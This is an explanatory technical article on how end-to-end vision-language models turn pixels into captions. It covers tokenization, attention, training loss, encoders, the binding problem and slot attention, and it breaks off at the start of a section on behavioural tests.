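# End-to-end models that caption images and video: how they reason and how far their internals can be inspected

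## How an end-to-end model turns pixels into a caption

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images or video together with text and produces text. It writes a caption one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots that accept photographs and tools that describe pictures to blind people run on such models. "End-to-end" means that a single series of learned calculations turns the pixels into words. Engineers choose the model's structure and training data, but they don't write a step that finds the objects in the picture and passes on a list of them, unlike in earlier captioners built on object detectors.

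Researchers still disagree about two consequences of that design: whether the network forms a separate internal code for each object even though nobody programmed it to, and whether people can oversee a system whose intermediate steps they can read only in part. Both questions depend on what those steps are. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that Google released in March 2025 with its weights free to download, is a good example because its design is ordinary and its dimensions are public, though stronger models have long since overtaken it.

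### One image through Gemma 3 4B

The software first resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels, whatever its original shape, and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all. Each pixel has three numbers (for red, green and blue), so a patch is a list of 588 numbers and the whole picture is about 2.4 million. The grid is the same whatever the picture shows, so a cat's ear may straddle four patches, and a single patch may contain part of the ear and part of a curtain.

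A part of the network called the vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Gemma 3's encoder has about 417 million weights, the numbers that training sets. It is a transformer, a type of network that works in layers. Each layer takes in a sequence of vectors, one per position, and outputs an updated vector for each position. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation, and nearly everything researchers inspect inside these models is an activation or is computed from activations.

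Positions exchange information through attention. From the vector at each position a layer computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how much the first takes from the second. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, write the operation in its standard form:

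Attention(q, k, v) = softmax(q kᵀ / √d + M) v

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. If a position scores 2 against one position and 0 against two others, about 79% of the average comes from the first and about 11% from each of the others. The mask M adds minus infinity to the score of any pair the designers want to block, which makes that pair's weight zero. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel and adds their output to each position's existing vector. Then a small network processes each position on its own.

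Inside the vision encoder, every patch can draw on information from every other patch. By the last layer, the vector at the ear's position in the grid can hold information from the whole cat, or from the curtain. The vector keeps its position but no longer represents only that part of the image, so anyone trying to locate an object in the network has to account for this mixing.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model next averages neighboring vectors to shrink the grid from 64 by 64 to 16 by 16. This leaves 256 vectors, each representing a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The connector, a small learned module that Google's *Gemma explained* calls MultiModalProjector, then multiplies each vector by a matrix to give it 2,560 numbers, the length of the language model's input vectors. The resulting 256 vectors, called visual tokens, contain about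 655,000 numbers in total, a little over a quarter as many as the pixels contained.

This compression inevitably loses information. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that using a fixed resolution can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. The team's remedy, Pan and Scan, crops a large or elongated image into several pieces and encodes each one separately, which requires more computation.

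The user's request takes a shorter road. A tokenizer splits it into word-pieces from a vocabulary of about 262,000, and each piece has its own learned vector of 2,560 numbers. In the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, with Gemma's numbers put in, the joined row is

x = [p₁, …, p₂₅₆, e₁, …, eₙ]

where each p is a visual token and each e a word-piece. *PaliGemma* (2024), which documents an earlier Google model, has the same order: the image, then the prompt, then the caption as it grows. From here on the layers apply the same matrices to both kinds of vector.

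Gemma 3 4B has 34 of these layers. Their mask lets a word-piece draw only on earlier positions, since the later ones do not exist yet when the model is writing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) notes that image tokens are an exception and attend to one another in both directions. When the picture comes before the question, its tokens can therefore draw on the whole picture but on none of the text. The model finishes computing the picture's activations before it writes the first word of the caption, and it uses the same stored results for every later word. One picture produces 34 × 256 = 8,704 of these activations, or about 22 million numbers, none of which has a label.

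The model produces the caption one word-piece at a time, at the last position in the row. After layer 34, it multiplies the activation there by a large matrix to get a score for each word-piece in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "A dog asleep on a", the model might give "sofa" 0.4, "couch" 0.3 and "red" 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread across the rest of the vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable word-piece or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the row and runs the layers again for the new position. It repeats this until it picks a special marker that ends the text.

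Once the model picks a word, it treats that word like any other input. Suppose the picture shows a dog, but the model samples "cat" as the second word. It would then predict the next word from both the picture and the word "cat", and the most probable continuation might well fit "cat" better than the picture.

### Video is a longer row

Video enters by the same door. The software takes a number of frames from the clip, cuts each into patches, encodes them, and lays all the resulting tokens end to end. Kim and colleagues give the count of patches as

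N = T × (H / p) × (W / p)

for T frames of H by W pixels and patches p pixels wide. After pooling, the model they studied most closely (LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model which they trained further on video) has 144 tokens for each frame. With 8 frames that makes 8 × 144 = 1,152 visual tokens. Each frame gets a little over half of what Gemma 3 spends on a single still.

A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. If the model receives only eight, evenly spaced, they are about seven and a half seconds apart. If a glass falls from a table in that gap, the input contains a whole glass and then a broken one, but not the fall. A bird that crosses the view in three seconds may not appear in any of the frames. Fast or repeated motion is also hard to capture, because a few stills cannot distinguish one wave of a hand from five. A caption that mentions the glass falling may still be correct,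 but it is a guess about what happened between two frames.

Some designs preserve a little of the motion between frames. NAVER's model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) uses patches that are 14 by 14 pixels and two frames deep, so each patch includes any change between its two frames. According to the model page for *MoonViT V2*, the encoder of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, merges tokens over time. This leaves room for more frames but makes the merged moments harder to tell apart.

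More tokens per frame do not always help. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a Google search model built on Gemma 4's vision encoder and trained with 280 tokens per still image and 140 per video frame. The paper reports that raising the token budget at test time kept improving results on scanned documents well past 280 tokens, but made results on video worse between 280 and 560. It suggests that very long token sequences may dilute attention. The model produces a single averaged vector for search and writes no captions, so the finding may carry over to captioning only in part.

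### The loss scores the words and nothing else

All these matrices start out as random numbers, or as numbers left over from some earlier training. What gives them their values is a loss, a single figure for how badly the model did on an example. For a picture with a caption of n word-pieces y₁ to yₙ, the standard loss, which Krojer and colleagues also use, is

L = −[log p(y₁ | image) + log p(y₂ | y₁, image) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, image)]

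Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word-piece that actually came next, given the picture, any instruction, and the true words so far. If the words of a three-word caption got probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30 using natural logarithms, and the loss L is 4.61. The loss would be zero if the model had given every correct word a probability of 1. For each weight being trained, the software calculates how a small change would affect L and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then moves on to the next batch of examples.

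The formula contains no term for objects. The loss depends on whether the network has located the dog, counted the dogs or kept the dog apart from the sofa only if this changes the probability of the next word. Any internal arrangement that yields the same probabilities gets the same loss. A model can lower its loss by learning to guess from the text alone, as well as by using the pixels. After "a man riding a", for example, "horse" is a fairly safe guess without any picture.

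In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a controlled comparison from Meta and New York University, the loss falls on text tokens only, so visual tokens have no target of their own. The part of the network that processes the image therefore learns only through the text tokens' attention to the visual tokens. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, observed this in models they trained without a ready-made vision encoder. The loss on image-text data fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. During the drop, the share of attention that went to visual tokens in layer 12 of one model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. They hypothesize that raw visual tokens are useless at first, so the text tokens ignore them and the visual tokens barely improve, until they become just useful enough to attract attention and learning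 speeds up.

Gemma 3 was trained with a variant of this loss. At each position, it learned to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for 256 sampled word-pieces, instead of learning from only the one correct word-piece. This gives the model more information per word, but the training target still covers only words.

### Where the encoder's knowledge comes from

Most models avoid the slow start by using a vision encoder that has already been trained at length separately. The encoder is usually contrastive, and the best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Two networks, one for images and one for text, each turn their input into a single vector. Training moves the vector of a photograph closer to the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. CLIP does this by learning to pick the caption that belongs to each image from all the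 captions in the batch.

SigLIP, published by Google researchers in 2023, instead classifies each image-caption pair as matching or not, and it supplies Gemma 3's encoder. For an image vector x and a caption vector y, it computes a score s = t(x · y) + b, where t and b are learned numbers. The loss for that pair is −log σ(s) if the two belong together and −log σ(−s) if they do not, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

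Either way, each training image is paired with a caption for the whole picture, mostly text that appeared beside it on the web. After training, the captioning model uses the image network's patch vectors but not the text network. These vectors are a by-product of training, because the contrastive loss did not score them individually.

Brown and colleagues note that SigLIP 2, the 2025 successor, trained on 40 billion image-text samples, which they translate into 10 trillion image tokens. *SigLIP 2* (2025) also reports tests in which the developers attached the encoder to a language model and raised the image size from 224 to 384 pixels on a side, nearly tripling the number of tokens. The score for short captions of everyday photographs rose only from 142.7 to 143.8, while the score on questions about documents rose from 35.9 to 65.9. A model can therefore score well on short captions even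 when the image resolution is too low to show fine detail.

### The stages of training

Once they have an encoder, developers train the language model, and for much of that training current models use images as well as text. The Gemma Team trained Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The team had earlier tuned the encoder on visual assistant tasks, but it kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout this stage and computed the image vectors in advance to save time. Caption errors in this stage therefore could not change what the encoder extracts from a picture. The NAVER team instead continued training its encoder, partly so that it would learn Korean material.

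Researchers choose the proportion of image data in the training mixture by experiment. Brown and colleagues settled on 70% text-only sequences and 30% image-text pairs. They replaced the original web captions in the pairs with new ones written by another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Machine-written captions are longer and more to the point than the web text they replace, but the new model is then trained to reproduce the captioning model's habits of description, including its mistakes.

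Detailed human captions are scarcer and probably better. For PixMo-Cap, a collection from the Allen Institute for AI, people described pictures aloud and software turned the recordings into text, averaging 167 words and 9 sentences per picture. Krojer and colleagues used this collection to show that a model can learn to caption with little training. They joined three frozen language models to three frozen vision encoders and trained only a three-layer connector between them, for 12,000 steps of 8 examples each. An automatic judge rated the resulting captions from 1 to 10. Combinations with CLIP or SigLIP averaged 6.8, while those with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, averaged 4.4. Qwen2-VL-7B, a fully trained model, scored 8.5.

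A language model whose weights were trained only on text can write passable captions from a vision encoder's vectors after fewer than 100,000 training examples, provided the encoder was itself trained on captions. Such an encoder has already learned much of the link between images and words before it is connected to the language model.

After pre-training, the model undergoes instruction tuning, where it trains on requests paired with good answers. A request might be to describe a photograph, read a chart or say which of two boxes is larger. For Gemma 3, a large teacher model again supplied much of the training signal. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Gemma Team lists rewards for helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, following instructions and multilingual ability.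 Some come from models of human preference and others from automatic checks of code or mathematical results. The team lists no separate reward for whether an image description is true. Training on human preferences may sometimes discourage a false caption, but only when the person judging it notices the error.

### From Show and Tell to models without an encoder

Google researchers used the same loss before this architecture existed, in Show and Tell (2014). In that system, an image-classification network reduced the picture to one vector, and a recurrent network generated a sentence from it. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) froze a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model, and trained new layers that let the text attend to the image. LLaVA, which a group around the University of Wisconsin–Madison published in 2023, was simpler. It used a single learned matrix to convert CLIP's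 patch vectors so that they could be placed alongside the word vectors in the language model's input. GPT-4 wrote much of its training dialogue.

Most models since then follow that pattern, using a connector to join a separately pretrained encoder and language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) call this the standard blueprint in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. These assembled models differ from native multimodal models, which train on images and text together from the start. Brown and colleagues found a reason to prefer native training. When they kept the number of image-text examples the same but introduced them only after a quarter or more of training, the models were clearly worse at answering questions about pictures.

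Companies use "native" loosely, so finding out how a model is built requires checking how it takes in pixels. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents joint training on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens as native, although that training extended an existing text model, Kimi K2. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls Gemma 4 natively multimodal, yet four of the model's five sizes have a frozen vision encoder.

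Gemma 4's encoders improve on Gemma 3's by keeping the picture's proportions and letting the user choose a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens. The budget matters most for fine print. On questions about infographics, the largest model scores 92.0 with 1,120 tokens and 82.8 with 280.

Unlike the other Gemma 4 sizes, the 12B model has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns each square of 48 by 48 pixels into a vector for the language model, which also receives the square's coordinates. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that separate encoders add delay and take up memory. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces encoder-free models from Fuyu in 2023 through EVE to NEO, and extends NEO's design to several images at once and to video.

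Moonshot kept a vision encoder in Kimi K3, but started it from random weights and trained it together with the language model to predict the next word-piece, with no contrastive stage. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, uses a four-layer network instead of an encoder.

| Model | Pixels behind one visual token, after resizing | From pixels to token | Encoder during the main training |
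|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 × 56 | encoder with 417 million weights, averaging, one matrix | frozen |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48 × 48 | encoder with 550 million weights, pooling | frozen |
| Kimi K3 | 28 × 28 | encoder with about 400 million weights, merging, small network | learns from random weights |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 × 48 | one matrix multiplication | none |
| Inkling-Small | 40 × 40 | four-layer network | none |

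Researchers disagree about whether dropping the encoder hurts performance. Chen and colleagues trained models of 11 sizes, with and without an encoder, and fitted curves of loss against computation. Models without an encoder did worse on image-text data throughout the range tested, but they improved faster as computation increased. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what they estimate for Kimi K2.5. In this forecast, encoder-free models catch up considerably later on captions than on science problems, where much of the answer depends on language.

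Brown and colleagues, by contrast, found that encoder-free models trailed models with encoders on visual questions at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion weights. The encoder-free models still trailed after the researchers enlarged the language model by as many weights as the encoder would have had. Adding a set of weights that only visual tokens use helped. These weights did not need pretraining, and they worked about equally well in a separate encoder or in the first layers of the language model.

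The two studies differ in their data, their model types and how they count computation. Chen and colleagues count only the computation spent on image-text batches, while Brown and colleagues count all of it. For now, the gap that Brown and colleagues report deserves more weight because they measured it, whereas the crossing point that Chen and colleagues predict lies beyond their largest run.

An end-to-end model has no separate vision encoder, but its early layers can do similar work. Harwath and colleagues ran 797 photographs through Gemma 4 12B, placing a blank text, the photograph's own caption or captions of other photographs before each one, so that the visual tokens could draw on the text from the first layer. Up to layer 12 of 48, the activations for the picture stayed almost the same whatever the text was, and after that they began to diverge. In a second test, on questions that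 need both a picture and a sound recording, the researchers kept picture, sound and text separate through the early layers and then merged them. The model answered as accurately as when it had all three together from the start. The first quarter of Gemma 4 12B thus behaves much like a vision encoder, although it was not designed as one. In Inkling-Small, the picture's activations stay stable across different texts until layer 10 of 42, and the text changes them only slightly after that.

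## Why the design does not require a separate representation for each object

Unlike models such as Gemma 3, the leading captioners of 2017 and 2018 listed the objects in a picture before writing a caption, and a person could read that list. These older systems show what a programmed object representation looks like and why engineers gave it up.

### Captioners that started from a list of objects

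In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) placed an object detector, Faster R-CNN, in front of the network that wrote the caption. The detector proposed boxes around likely objects, removed near-duplicates and labelled the rest from a vocabulary of 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes, leaving at most 100 boxes per picture. The software averaged the visual features inside each box into a vector of 2,048 numbers. For each word of the caption, the captioning network gave every box a weight and took the weighted average of the vectors. The captions scored 113.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote, when the network used the boxes, and 105.4 when it used a plain 10-by-10 grid of features from a standard image classifier.

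Anyone could print the boxes with their labels, but the sentence network received only the vectors, so it could write "cat" while giving most of the weight to a box labelled "dog". *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tied words to the boxes. Its network wrote a sentence with gaps that each pointed to a numbered box, as in "region 17 is sitting at region 123 with region 3". A later step looked up the detector's category for each box, chose singular or plural, and picked a more exact word where one fitted, which produced "A puppy is sitting at a table with a cake."

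Swapping the detector therefore changed the caption. For one photograph, a detector that could recognize only "person" and "sandwich" led to a caption about a person with a sandwich. A detector with more categories led to a caption about a teddy bear with a plate of food, and one with still more led to a caption that called the toy "Mr. Ted" and mentioned a pie on the table. Someone checking a wrong caption could see whether the detector had mislabelled a box or the sentence network had pointed to the wrong box. The verbs and prepositions still came from an ordinary neural network, so there was no similar record for a word such as "sitting".

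The list also depended on the detector's vocabulary. Neural Baby Talk needed a new detector covering 601 classes for *nocaps* (2018), which tests captioning of objects missing from the usual caption training data.

Speed was one reason the field dropped the detector. Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020, *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*) trained a network to detect objects, but at run time they skipped the boxes and used its grid of feature vectors directly. This made almost no difference to the results. Accuracy on questions about photographs was 66.27% with the grid and 66.13% with boxes, and CIDEr scores for captions were 113.8 and 113.9. Answering a question took 18 milliseconds per picture with the grid and 889 with boxes. Training on objects did improve accuracy. In a related comparison, a grid from a network trained on labelled objects and attributes scored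 64.37%, against 61.52% for one trained only to classify whole images.

Grids also made it easy to train the whole system on its final answers. This is harder with boxes because improving their positions probably requires more hand-drawn boxes. Kim, Son and Kim (2021), in *ViLT*, added that a detector's fixed vocabulary limits what the rest of the model can express. They replaced the detector with one matrix applied to patches of 32 by 32 pixels and reported a model tens of times faster than those built on detectors. These comparisons were based on accuracy and speed, so having a list of objects that a person could check did not count in a detector's favor.

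### The binding problem

Without a list of objects, the network has to keep track of which features belong together, a task called binding. Suppose objects come in 10 colours and 10 shapes. If the network has one unit for each combination, such as a number that is high when a red square is present, it needs 10 × 10 = 100 units. If combinations share units, with one for each colour and one for each shape, it needs 10 + 10 = 20. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) calls the first scheme a conjunctive code and the second a compositional code.

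The gap widens quickly. With 10 sizes and 10 textures as well, the conjunctive code needs 10,000 units and the compositional code 40. A compositional code also makes it easier to generalise, since whatever the network has learned about squares carries over to a square in a colour it has never seen. The trouble starts when there are two objects and the network adds up their features:

red square and blue circle = red + square + blue + circle

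blue square and red circle = blue + square + red + circle

The two sums are the same, so no later calculation can recover which object was red from the sum alone. A conjunctive code can distinguish these scenes, but not two red squares, because both turn on the same unit.

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before it arose in captioning models. Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980) proposed that people register colours and shapes across the whole visual field at once, but have to attend to one place at a time to join them correctly. In 1982 Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported that people who briefly saw several coloured shapes sometimes combined the colour of one with the shape of another.

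Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) raised a related objection to neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, because the same symbols can fill different positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that units joined only by association don't guarantee this ability, and that a network which did would merely implement a symbol system. In 1990, Paul Smolensky answered with a method that multiplies the vector for each part by a vector for its role and adds the products, so that the sum preserves who loves whom.

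Smolensky's method also works for the coloured shapes, with position as the role. The network needs a unit for each feature at each position, which makes 2 × 20 = 40 units for two positions. Adding "left" and "right" to the sums above would not help, because both scenes contain a left and a right. A red square on the left and a blue circle on the right turn on red-left, square-left, blue-right and circle-right. With the colours exchanged, the active units are blue-left, square-left, red-right and circle-right, so the network can tell the two scenes apart. It has fewer than half the units of the conjunctive code, though this saving disappears as the number of positions grows.

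A transformer doesn't need a separate representation for each object because it doesn't add all the features together at the start. It keeps a sequence of vectors, one per patch or group of patches, and each carries information about its position. If a red square is to the left of a blue circle, one vector can encode red, square and left, and another can encode blue, circle and right. But attention outputs a weighted average, so weighting both vectors equally produces the same ambiguous mixture as adding the features at the start. Binding features to the correct object therefore depends on attention giving most of its weight to the relevant vectors.

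This is hard in a crowded picture. Suppose the model is looking for a green T among 49 other letters, each of which is either green or a T but not both, and each matching feature adds 3 to the attention score. The target scores 6 and the others score 3 each, so softmax gives the target only 29% of the attention. With a conjunctive code, the others would score 0 and the target would get 89%.

Haputhanthri and colleagues looked for this kind of interference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They showed it one letter at a time, in four shapes and four colours at 81 positions, then averaged the activations for each combination of shape and colour and compared the averages. Under a compositional code, a red T should be fairly similar to a red L and a green T, and less similar to a green L. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with that pattern and at 0.63 with the pattern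 for a conjunctive code. In crowded pictures, the model's attention also went mainly to the wrong letters that shared a feature with the target. The similarity test used only one object per picture and averaged over positions, so it shows how the model represents features but not how it keeps two objects apart.

### What the architecture leaves open

No part of an end-to-end captioner requires a separate representation for each object. The patches come from a fixed grid, so in Gemma 3 a dog that covers five by eight squares of the pooled grid is spread over 40 visual tokens, while two coins inside a single square share one token. Attention connects positions to one another and has no step that assigns a patch to an object. Since the training loss depends only on the words, a model could write "two dogs" using a feature that responds to pairs of dogs, without a representation of either dog.

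Without position information, a vision encoder cannot distinguish two identical patches. Their equal vectors give equal queries, keys and values, so they receive equal updates in every layer and remain equal. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* and conclude that only position information can distinguish identical patches. Two identical mugs can therefore have different activations simply because they are in different places.

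Some cognitive scientists argue that vision transformers can't bind features into objects at all. As Li and colleagues summarise the case, these networks have no mechanism for grouping features flexibly, have no feedback loops for refining a grouping, and don't process symbols. Li and colleagues reply that a network could learn to bind without a built-in mechanism. Information about which patches belong to the same object should help the network predict, so training may lead it to encode that information.

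Training on the caption loss could teach a model to bind each colour to its object. For a picture captioned "a grey dog on a red sofa", a model that detects both colours but can't tell which belongs to the dog might give "grey" and "red" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69 at the word "grey". A model that binds correctly and gives "grey" 0.95 has a loss of only 0.05. Over millions of captions, this difference favours binding, but the pressure is weak when the colour is predictable from language alone. For example, a model doesn't need to bind yellow to the banana to write "a yellow banana".

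Li and colleagues support their reply with a probe that predicted from two patch vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. It was much more accurate for some encoders than for others, depending on their training. But even perfect predictions would not amount to a code for the object, because belonging together is a relation between two patches. That relation can also come in degrees. If an ear belongs with a collar at 0.8 and the collar with a lead at 0.7, but the ear with the lead at only 0.3, these scores don't determine how many objects there are.

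### Four tests of a discrete object representation

Since researchers use "object representation" for everything from a patch that responds to dogs to a symbol-like pointer, the claim needs a stricter definition. Here, a model has a discrete object representation if it has a separate internal code for one individual object that passes four tests:

1. Two objects that look identical have different codes.
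2. Researchers can locate the code, meaning they can name the layers, positions and directions in the activations where it lies.
3. The code is independent of the object's features. If the red mug turns blue, its code stays the same.
4. Changing the code changes the output accordingly. If researchers exchange the codes of two mugs, the model should describe each with the other's features.

The box numbers in Neural Baby Talk nearly pass all four tests by design. Two identical puppies in separate boxes have different numbers, the numbers can be read directly, and "region 17" contains nothing about colour or species. Pointing a gap in the caption to another box changes the word that fills it.

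Passing one or two of the tests is much easier than passing all of them. Almost any vision transformer can pass the test of different codes, because position alone makes the codes differ. A direction that signals "dog somewhere in the picture" is easy to find, but it is the same for every dog. A probe may read out information that the rest of the network never uses, so the definition includes a test of what happens when the code changes.

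A code for position is the hardest case to classify. It differs between identical objects and does not depend on their colour, and changing it may well redirect the model from one object to another. Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, cite evidence that trained models use such codes. In a still picture, a code for a place can also identify the object there. Video could distinguish a code for an object from a code for a place, because only the object's code should stay with the object when it moves.

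### Building the objects in

Some researchers don't wait for object codes to emerge and instead build a place for them into the network. The usual method is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. A slot is a vector that can hold any object in the picture. The method turns a large set of patch vectors into a small set of slots as follows:

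1. The software draws a starting vector for each slot at random from one learned distribution.
2. For each patch n and slot k, it computes a score M(n,k), the dot product of the patch's key and the slot's query divided by √D, where D is their length.
3. Softmax turns the scores of each patch into shares that add up to one across the slots: A(n,k) = exp M(n,k) / Σⱼ exp M(n,j).
4. Each slot takes a weighted average of the patches' value vectors, using its shares divided by their total: Σₙ A(n,k) vₙ / Σₙ A(n,k).
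5. A small recurrent network combines that average with the slot's previous vector, and the process returns to step 2. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

The important difference from ordinary attention is in step 3. In a normal transformer layer, the weights add up to one over the positions that a vector reads from, so any number of vectors can draw heavily on the same patch. In slot attention, the weights for each patch add up to one across the slots, so when one slot takes more of a patch, less is left for the others. With two slots, if a patch scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, about 88% of it goes to the first and 12% to the second. This competition pushes the slots towards different parts of the picture. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares it to soft k-means clustering, a standard method of sorting points around a few moving centres, except that slot attention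 uses a learned measure of similarity.

The training needs no object labels. A decoder draws a partial picture and a mask from each slot separately, the software combines these into one image, and the loss measures how far that image is from the original. Locatello and colleagues ignored the background and scored how well the resulting groups of pixels matched the true objects, with 100 as a perfect match. On three sets of simple computer-made scenes, slot attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5. A version that produced the same number of vectors with an ordinary small network scored only 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1, so the separation came from the competition for patches and not merely from having a few vectors.

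*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) found that earlier slot methods gave no meaningful results on photographs, and got slots to work on them by using features from a pretrained vision encoder. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, point out that one object may still be spread over several slots, and that a model may answer a question correctly using the wrong slot. Slots are easy to locate and any slot can hold any object, but their contents mix the object's identity with its colour and shape, so they don't automatically pass the test of independence.

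### Whether slots improve binding

If vision-language models needed a separate code for each object, adding slots should make them better at answering questions. Dev and colleagues tested this using LLaVA's training recipe. They gave the language model the encoder's patch vectors in one version and slots built on the same type of encoder in others, and kept the rest of the training the same. They compared four slot methods, using two generations of the DINO encoder and language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

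The table gives the results for DINOv2 with Qwen2.5-7B. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a named object is in the picture. GQA contains questions about objects and their relations, and CV-Bench covers counting, spatial relations and depth. RefCOCO tests whether the model can locate an object from a description.

| Input to the language model | POPE | GQA | CV-Bench | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
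| Patch vectors | 87.9 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 82.6 | 54.5 | 60.4 | 29.6 |
| FT-DINO slots | 82.4 | 53.7 | 60.8 | 41.4 |
| GLASS slots | 82.6 | 54.4 | 60.4 | 37.3 |

The slots did worst at finding a particular object from a description, where they might have been expected to help most. Patch vectors generally scored higher than slots, though Dev and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that patch vectors won in all settings. With the smallest language model, for example, GLASS scored 46.7 on CV-Bench and the patch vectors 44.3. The general pattern also held when they replaced DINO, which learns without text, with CLIP. With a 3-billion-weight language model, patch vectors from CLIP scored 55.8 on GQA and slots built on CLIP scored 51.9.

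One possible explanation is that seven slots, the usual number, are too few. Singh and colleagues had run a similar comparison and judged slots more favorably for this reason. Their best slot model scored 58.3 on GQA with 7 vectors, while DINOv2's patch vectors scored 61.8 with 196. A model given random noise instead of a picture scored 40.3. The slots therefore achieved about 84% of the patch vectors' gain over noise with less than 4% of the vectors. This is a good result for compression, but it gives less support to the idea that object codes make a model reason better.

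Dev and colleagues then increased the number of slots in FT-DINO. With the language model Vicuna-7B, it scored 82.3 on POPE using 7 slots, 83.7 using 64 and 83.2 using 144, all well below the 86.8 for patch vectors. The number of slots was therefore not the main problem, at least for this method.

Dev and colleagues kept the region that each slot covered but replaced the slot's vector with the average of the DINOv2 patch vectors in that region. For FT-DINO with seven slots, this raised accuracy at naming the object's category from 49.1% to 61.2%, and the CV-Bench score from 55.5 to 58.5. They conclude that turning patches into slots loses information beyond what averaging loses. For DINOSAURv2, however, the same replacement made almost no difference. Category accuracy was 62.8% either way, and the CV-Bench scores were 56.5 and 56.2. FT-DINO's slots have 256 numbers each and DINOSAURv2's have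 768, so the loss may have more to do with FT-DINO's shorter vectors, or with its changes to the encoder, than with the use of slots.

Good grouping seems to help when the vectors are equally informative. When both methods used averaged patch vectors, FT-DINO's regions led to better answers than DINOSAURv2's, which match real objects less well. Dev and colleagues also report that patch vectors separate objects of all sizes better than slots do, except that FT-DINO's slots did better on large objects. That comparison is biased towards the patch vectors, because the probe used to extract their grouping was trained on hand-labelled objects and the slots were not.

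Patch vectors don't solve the binding problem either. Dev and colleagues used a separate detector to find the objects that a question mentions and blacked out the rest of the picture. On POPE, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 78.7 to 81.9 and LLaVA-1.5 from 80.5 to 81.7. On CV-Bench, both models gained about one point. If the models could reliably ignore irrelevant objects, blacking them out should have changed little.

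The next experiment tested whether the interference came from the encoder, which mixes information between patches, or from the language model. For Qwen2.5-VL, it combined visual tokens from the original pictures and from copies with the background blacked out. Using the object's tokens from the blacked-out copy, where the surroundings could not have affected them, and the background tokens from the original barely improved the POPE score, to 79.1. Using the background tokens from the blacked-out copy and the object's tokens from the original raised it to 81.5, most of the full improvement. This points to the language model, because the score barely improved when the original background tokens were still in its input.

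Some of the gain on POPE may come from the detector, though. Many POPE questions name an object that isn't in the picture. By the procedure described, a detector that correctly finds nothing would black out the whole picture, which makes "no" an easy answer. CV-Bench is less open to this problem, and there the two combinations differed by only 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5.

Slots try to separate all the objects at once. Haputhanthri and colleagues instead trained models to take objects one at a time, much as Treisman and Gelade proposed that people do. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL wrote the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before it answered. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, it could still count 11 to 15 objects, whereas a version trained to give the number directly fell to 0% on larger counts. The written coordinates also give a person a list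 of objects to check, which end-to-end captioners normally lack. But every training example needed a worked list, and on real photographs both versions had trouble even with counts within their training range.

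## What behavioural tests show about perception and reasoning

The most direct way to study a captioning model is to give it a picture and a question and check its answer. Outsiders can do this even with closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose activations they cannot see. But the answer alone doesn't show why a model got a question wrong, or whether it used the picture when it got one right.

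### Easy questions, asked many times

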